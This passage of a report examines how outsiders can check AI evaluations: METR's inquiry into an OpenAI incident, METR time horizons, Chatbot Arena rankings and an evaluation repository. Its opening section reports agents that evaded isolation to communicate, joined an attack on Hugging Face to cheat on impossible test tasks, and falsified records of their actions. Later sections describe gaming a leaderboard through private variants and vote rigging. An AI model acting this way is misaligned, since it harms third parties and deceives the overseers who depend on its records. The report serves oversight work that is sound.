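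METR found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for information about how the test would score them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials.

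METR and OpenAI had agreed on July 29 that the inquiry would cover seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and planned remedies, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

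The last exclusion is probably the most important, because predicting whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way requires knowing what produced the behaviour in this one. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the company reported rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model, and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". Readers therefore have an outside account of the agents' behaviour but must rely on OpenAI's explanation of its origin. Apollo Research had proposed in July that outsiders examine training runs as well as finished models, because a tendency to deceive might peak partway through training and no longer be visible by the end. Michael Chen, a science adviser to California's emergency services office, linked to that proposal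 after reading both reports and called for a third-party examination of the training findings.

METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. At OpenAI it got some of it:

| What METR said it would need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
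| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little of the agent's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

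### What a reader can check in the incident report

Readers can check a few of the surrounding facts elsewhere. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which supports the explanation that impossible tasks led agents to cheat. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matches the transcripts. This is good corroboration because Hugging Face was the victim and has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI.

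Readers have to trust METR on the main findings, because outsiders can't recount the 1,200 agents, the 700 attackers or the falsified transcripts. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred, so the public version paraphrases some of them. A reader can judge whether an excerpt supports the interpretation next to it but can't tell whether it is typical. To test how complete their evidence was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Readers can see that this method is sensible but can't repeat the test.

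Some of METR's statements depend in turn on OpenAI, which attested that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps from the days between June 26, when the agreed period began, and early July. METR labels these statements as OpenAI's, so a careful reader can at least see which claims rest on OpenAI's word.

More unusually, trusting the inquiry also means trusting AI agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so METR handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could have made the published anecdotes too charitable.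 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but say they might not have noticed if it had.

Open evidence would have helped most here. Other researchers could have run the same transcripts through a different company's model and compared the answers. The transcripts record an attack on a real company, so OpenAI could hardly publish them as they stand, but it could give them to a second team under the same confidentiality terms.

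OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to say whether the removals mattered, and it states at the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and can change how much a reader trusts the rest of the report. In the equivalent notice in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that study's headline claim that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Without the notice, a reader might have taken the remaining evidence for the whole basis of the claim.

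Outsiders who doubt either report have no procedure for disputing it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the OpenAI report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI, not METR. The commenter accused the company of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted a law to require this after serious incidents if companies don't volunteer it. The criticism is about access because outsiders can dispute little else without the transcripts.

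### How METR calculates a time horizon

Outsiders have much more information about METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

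The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the model reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability, which is why METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

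METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the result. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

The analysis code and run data are public, including whether METR measured or only estimated the human time for each task. METR has published the text and solutions of only 34 of the 228 tasks, and it publishes the average human time for a task without the individual timings. Outsiders can therefore recompute a model's horizon from its scores, or replace the logistic curve with another rule, but for most tasks they can't judge whether an answer deserved its score. They also rely on METR's staff to decide which successes to discount as cheating, a step that roughly halved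 the estimate for GPT-5.4.

A new measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks and about a thousand runs, and human reviewers have to check the suspicious ones. Reworking the published scores takes far less effort, because nobody has to run the models again.

### What outsiders found in the data

The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the scores with a Bayesian version of item response theory, a method exam boards use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It confirmed METR's main trend, finding that horizons doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's own figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The data give much weaker support to any particular forecast, because four different growth curves fitted them about equally well but implied different dates for future horizons. Steady exponential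 growth would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work in mid-2032 on average, while an accelerating curve would reach it in late 2029.

The post also argued that METR overstated the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success more than the easy ones raise it. The post claimed that METR ignored this variation and in effect reported the horizon for a task of typical difficulty. METR's side pointed out in reply that METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, so the variation already makes the curve shallower. For the newest model in the data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes under the post's "typical" method and about 5 minutes under its preferred method. The post's author then admitted misdescribing METR's method but didn't withdraw the low estimate.

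Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed with the post's definition of the 80% horizon, but a similar model Barry had built gave 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected the gap arose because the post had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length somebody had estimated. The author replied that this could explain it. So the same scores had produced 80% horizons from about an eighth of METR's figure to about double it, and the participants could trace much of the disagreement to one column of the dataset. They didn't agree on a number, and nobody had the authority to set one.

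Fithian (2026) questions the time-horizon scale in a later re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Fithian's estimates also did better on tests of predictive accuracy.

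METR has found problems of its own. Until March 2026 its code included a term that made the fitted curves too shallow, and correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake and then tries other changes, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Change to the calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
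|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | about 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks | about 7 hours 10 minutes |

In the second row, counterintuitively, a model that did better would get a lower score, because the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the best fit is a shallower curve, which crosses 50% further out. The effect in the third row is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out zero. For the last row, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks. Anthropic said no, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at a handful of tasks of one type. An outsider can reproduce the drop from 12 hours to 7 but has to take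 Anthropic's word for part of the explanation.

If a regulator had set a limit of eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have been above or below it depending on which of these calculations the regulator chose. METR replies that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside its published confidence intervals, which are very wide, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the statistics, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

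The small number of tasks also makes cheating easier. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range covered by only 14 of METR's tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A reply accepted that single measurements are noisy and open to gaming but defended the overall trend, which also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar results from other datasets. Both points seem right, which makes the chart decent evidence that AI agents are improving quickly but weak evidence that one company's new model beats another's.

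### The November 2026 version

METR has had to keep changing its test as models become too capable for it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Human testers had completed only 5 of those 31, and METR estimated how long the others take. With the new task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Because METR published both sets of data, readers can see that the faster growth in the new version comes partly from the change of tasks.

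By May, version 1.1 was also nearing the limit of what it could measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR said it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to the model's cheating.

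The current version of METR's time-horizon data dates from November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, which cites an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than humans.

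The new tasks seem a better guide to whether AI can do research, but they may make the measurement less open. A program can score a coding task the same way every time, whereas a judgement of how useful an evaluation design is depends on who makes it. If METR published the designs with its staff's reasons, outsiders could dispute the judgements but not recompute them.

### Conditions for independence

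In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, AVERI's Miles Brundage and Charles Foster of METR, all in a personal capacity. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Companies should, in their view, invite several evaluation groups and let them report where they disagree with each other and with company staff. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, and protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if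 they reach unflattering conclusions.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI met some of these conditions. METR took no payment. OpenAI commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response but stands by its conclusions. The inquiry fell short on redaction, because OpenAI could remove anything non-public, while the letter would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Also, only one team investigated, so readers could not learn whether a second would have disagreed.

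The most common objection to evaluators of this kind is that they need the goodwill of the companies they evaluate, and METR concedes much of it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they say this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR also used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI over the six days. The fee rules that AVERI and the Illinois legislature have drawn up would not remove METR's dependence on goodwill, because METR could still lose access to the next incident.

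METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher because they can't compare the text with the evidence. The same pressure could do less damage to the time horizons, because anyone who ran the public code on the public scores could find out if METR had biased the calculation in a developer's favour. A lenient decision about whether an answer counted as cheating would be much harder to spot.

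Employees who talk to evaluators may be at risk too. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). Korbak wrote on X that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

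OpenAI disputes this, saying an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly which policies or what information. A company needs rules about what its staff may tell outsiders, even invited ones, and someone could break those rules while doing useful safety work. Without seeing the messages or the policies, the public can't tell which account is right.

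Whichever it is, the dispute could make inquiries like METR's harder. The researchers who spoke to METR in August explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets, which METR could not have learned from the transcripts alone. The three dismissed researchers fear that how OpenAI communicated about their removal has already discouraged open disagreement about safety. The open letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations between evaluators and staff, but it would protect only the evaluators from retaliation. A written rule on what employees may share with an evaluator, agreed before the inquiry starts and published with the scope, would protect staff and the company's secrets.

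### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even an independent evaluation may achieve little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the largest attempt so far in this debate to count how often companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the centre, part of Harvard's Kennedy School, collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

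The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They documented effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

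The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a developer that quietly repaired a fault, or announced a repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to do this, since admitting a fault is embarrassing and describing it may help attackers. The rate of repair is probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. But an outsider can't distinguish a silent repair from no repair, and the Belfer Center study claims only that there is little public evidence of consistent responses. Casper also signed the letter on embedded evaluators, so he has a known position on outside oversight, but readers can check the study's counts against public reports.

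The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends borrowing formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. For example, a company might have to publish a dated reply to each serious finding, and the evaluator might then retest the model. METR did no such follow-up at OpenAI because the agreed scope excluded the company's planned remedies. OpenAI has described what it intends to change, but METR's report provides no independent evidence on whether those changes will work.

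## How outsiders recomputed the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, judge the models' answers themselves, whereas at METR the staff decide whether an AI agent's answer passes. By early 2025, the site's operators had released their ranking code and roughly 2 million of their first 3 million votes, so outsiders could recompute the ranking from individual votes. Their work showed that a handful of votes can decide first place. But outsiders couldn't tell from the public votes that companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, and had to discover this by other means.

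### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't favour a famous name. Researchers from several universities launched the site in 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena*, an early description of the project, that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

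Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that analysts also apply to sports. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

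A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The site then converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a rating R equals 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β, give or take a constant that shifts every model equally. On that scale the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

Suppose one model has a rating of 1,450 and another 1,350. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. With a gap of 400 points, that chance is 91%, and with a gap of 10 points it is 51.4%.

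Ratings measure only how models compare with each other. The formula uses just wins, losses and ties, so two very poor answers can affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones.

Recomputing the ratings takes very little effort or money. The instructions for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's free software package, include a short program that downloads a public set of votes and fits the ratings. LMArena says it uses this package for all of its leaderboards.

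### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to check whether removing a small number of votes would change the top model. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, the method fits the ratings to all the votes, takes two closely ranked models, and estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. It then deletes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings in full. A change in the order confirms that removing those votes is enough to alter the ranking, but if the order stays the same, the estimate may have missed a small set that would change it. A check on about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

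In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect ratings in the Bradley–Terry model. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its rating about 19 times as far as a win. An AI judge rated both votes atypical, but that isn't enough reason to delete them, since a visitor may honestly prefer an unusual answer.

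Huang and colleagues repeated the check on several related datasets, including sister sites for images, web design and search. They also tried it with rankings that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap:

| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
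| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Search Arena has a lower figure in the last column because removing 25 votes brings another model into the tied group, which is easier than overtaking the leader.

These results mostly show that the top models were almost level. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100. They also ranked NBA teams from 109,892 games and found that removing 17 games changed the leader, but that gives little reason to distrust basketball results.

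MT-bench was the most robust of the AI datasets. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. It also covers only six models, so the gap between the top models may simply have been wider.

### Private tests missing from the public votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known investigation of the leaderboard, required much more than public votes. It covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They had noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer battles than they expected. When they asked the operators about it, they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model.

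LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues collected their own data. From January to March 2025, a script took part in about 150 battles a day, asked the models for their identity, and recorded the labels that the site revealed after the vote. LMArena discards votes in which a model's response reveals its identity, so the script did not distort the ratings. In 5,864 battles on the main site, the script found 27 unreleased variants whose responses identified them as Meta's, all shortly before Meta released Llama 4. It also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A smaller search of the vision leaderboard found 16 more from Meta.

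A model can be wrong about who made it. Some of LMArena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues could not identify the makers of 14 other variants. The count for Meta is still probably about right, since LMArena disputes many of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* but does not dispute that count.

Public records were more useful for working out who got the most battles, because LMArena publishes leaderboard snapshots that list each model's battle count. From these, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These shares matter because companies that run their own models can keep the prompts and learn what Arena's visitors like to ask.

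LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9% of battles, whereas the paper gave them only 8.8%. Most of this disagreement was about which models to call open. The paper counts fully open-source models separately from models that release only their weights, and its figures for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%.

The paper's comparison of sampling rates is less convincing. It reports that one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. But these are each provider's highest rates for any model on any day, taken from daily samples of as few as 100 battles. A company with many models had many more chances to get a high rate, which is the same kind of selection the paper criticises in the leaderboard.

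However, LMArena's May 2025 policy gave each new model five times the sampling weight of an ordinary one (LMArena, 2025), so 27 new variants would get as many battles as 135 ordinary models.

The different findings rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Two votes decided first place | Public votes |
| Each provider's share of the battles | Public snapshots of the leaderboard |
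| 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though LMArena listed only 47 as retired | Public snapshots and code |
| Meta had 27 private variants on the main site | The researchers' own script |
| Two identical models received different ratings | Cohere's private submissions |
| 7.3% of December 2024's prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025 | Prompts sent to Cohere's servers |
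| The ratings of Meta's 27 variants | Not public |

Someone who downloaded every public vote and recomputed every rating correctly would have learned nothing about the last four.

### The best of 27

Publishing only the best score from several model variants inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Every rating contains some random error because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. For n votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation of this error is about 347/√n points. In 2025, LMArena normally treated a rating as settled after 3,000 votes, when the standard deviation would be 6.34 points.

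Now suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants. Each has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that none of them does is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, or a little over one half. So in nearly half of such tests, the best variant overshoots by more than two standard deviations. Its average overshoot is also very close to two:

2.0 × 6.34 ≈ 12.7 points

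With 1,000 votes per variant, the same calculation gives about 22 points. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, √(2 ln N), which gives 2.57 standard deviations for 27 variants and so overstates the gain. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, while the exact calculation gives about 14. The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much luck alone raises a score.

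A 12.7-point advantage means winning about 52% of battles instead of 50%, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded table. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This was correct, since a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But such noise makes selective reporting effective, because a company that can choose between the two scores will keep the higher one.

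In practice, companies test variants that differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 different variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that any sizeable gain must come from finding a better model.

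The arithmetic largely supports LMArena on the second point. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will score about 42 points above the average after 3,000 votes. Only about 4 of those points will come from luck, and the rest will reflect voters' actual preferences. Picking the best of 27 is still unfair to a competitor who had only one attempt, and a variant that Arena's visitors prefer may be no better at anything else.

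Singh and colleagues have some evidence for this last worry. They trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the final training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge had marked the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure how human voters would respond. This objection is fair, although ArenaHard rankings closely match those from human votes.

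The two sides also disagree about whether LMArena favoured large companies. LMArena says any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January 2025, which it says was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena gave this conclusion some support by promising in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still calls the practice undisclosed, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

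### What the operators changed

In its policy of May 27, 2025, a month after the paper appeared, LMArena adopted some of the changes demanded in the paper. It said that all providers could test several variants. It would keep a public list of retired models from June 15, and from July 1 it would release every vote behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the published score would count as "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

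Further changes followed, most of which appear in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025):

- On July 14, LMArena tightened its filters against repeated prompts, which remove about 10% of votes, and against prompts that ask models to identify themselves, which remove less than 4%.
- On July 23, it began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often, which also widened the confidence intervals.
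- On September 17, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- On September 18, it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release, however few variants the company had tried.
- On November 14, it changed how it converts ratings into ranks.

The "preliminary" label is useful because new votes aren't affected by the luck that got the variant chosen. If a model has 3,000 votes when it wins a private contest and then receives 3,000 more, a rating based on all 6,000 will have half of the original 12.7-point bias, while a rating based only on the new votes will have none.

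Reweighting helps less with retired models because, although it can correct for how rarely a model appeared, it can't supply votes on the prompts people send now. Prompts have changed a lot. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task and found that retiring one halfway through a shift in tasks changed the final ranking.

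By 2026 Arena had dropped its promise to release every vote. Its April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), offers only "a fraction of the data" but still states that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what Arena has released. An outsider with a fraction of the votes can check that the method works and estimate the ratings, but can't confirm that the current leaderboard is correct. When first place depends on two votes, the public sample could easily put a different model first.

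The 2026 policy still lets companies test several variants and learn the results privately. A rating can now settle after as few as 1,000 votes, when chance affects it more. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. If a company offers a model on Arena before its general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they turn out to differ. Outsiders would struggle to check this because they have no copy of the tested version.

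Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated but apparently later version of the policy, limits the leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and supplied by their own developers. It does not change the rules on private testing and data.

Arena has not adopted the paper's two main recommendations: to publish the score of every private variant and to set a strict limit on their number, such as three at a time per company. Even publishing just the number of variants would let readers allow for the average overshoot in the best score, which is about 0.8 standard deviations for the best of three and 2.0 for the best of 27.

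### Dishonest votes and disputed rules

Outsiders also can't tell from the public votes whether voters were honest, because a record of two model names and a winner looks the same either way. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) measured the risk of manipulation on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. Without bot protection and similar defences, an attacker who could recognise a model's answers could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes, compared with the millions on the site. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including bot checks and logins, and estimated that these made an attack substantially more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that some strategies could raise a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes, and that the defences it tested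 still needed improvement.

An investigator would need information such as accounts, internet addresses and vote times to find out whether anyone has actually rigged the leaderboard. Arena couldn't publish all of this without exposing its visitors. It also filters votes before releasing any data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it removed the right ones. An auditor with confidential access could check for rigging and review the filtering.

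Even if every vote were honest and public, people could still disagree about how to count the votes, including how to treat ties. Suppose models A and B each face the same opponent 100 times. A wins 40 battles, loses 20 and ties 40, while B wins 62 and loses 38. Chatbot Arena's standard method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so B leads with 62% to A's 60%. If ties are left out, as the operators have also suggested, A leads with two-thirds to B's 62%. The better rule depends on whether a user cares more about a model winning often or rarely losing, which can't be determined from the votes.

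The site has changed its rules several times. It first used the Elo system, which updates ratings after each battle, and switched to fitting all the votes together in December 2023. The two methods can give different ratings from the same votes. There is a good technical reason for the change. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that an Elo score never settles on a model's true strength, while the combined fit does if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold.

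The November 2025 change to the ranking rule mainly affected how results are presented. Suppose the top two models have ratings of 1,450 and 1,445, each with a margin of error of 6 points. Under the old rule, both would rank first because their intervals overlap. Arena now ranks them first and second and shows a "rank spread" of 1 to 2 beside each. This gives careful readers more information than before, but it also lets a company advertise a near-tie as an outright win.

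Deciding whether to adjust for writing style is harder, because voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout. In August 2025, LMArena set its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry method while it studied how style affected votes. Adjusting for style makes sense if readers want to know which model gives the best information, but not if they want to know which answers people like. Announcing the rule before votes arrive would stop operators from choosing one that suits a favoured model, but readers who wanted something else from the ranking would still need to recompute it.

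## Every Eval Ever, a public repository of evaluation results

Most AI evaluation results are spread across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files, in formats that rarely match. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a network of AI evaluation researchers, launched Every Eval Ever to collect these results in one public database. By May it held about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., *Every Eval Ever*, 2026).

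The repository comes close to open attestation, because many parties contribute evidence that anyone may download, compare or dispute, and nobody issues a verdict. However, contributors don't sign their records, and many records contain a score without the model answers it was based on.

### From log file to public record

Suppose a university group tests an open-weight model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using Inspect AI, AISI's free testing software. Inspect saves a log of the settings, the scores and usually each question and answer. A converter copies the relevant details into a file in the repository's format. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for Inspect and two other widely used testing tools, HELM and lm-eval-harness, and volunteers have added more for public leaderboards.

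The format has five blocks:

| Block | What it holds | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who ran the test, whether they also made the model, and whether the score comes from a run or from a published document | Developers have a reason to report high scores |
| Model information | The model, and the service or software that ran it | The same weights can give different answers on different services |
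| General configuration | Settings such as the temperature (how random the answers are) and the token limit | These settings can change the score |
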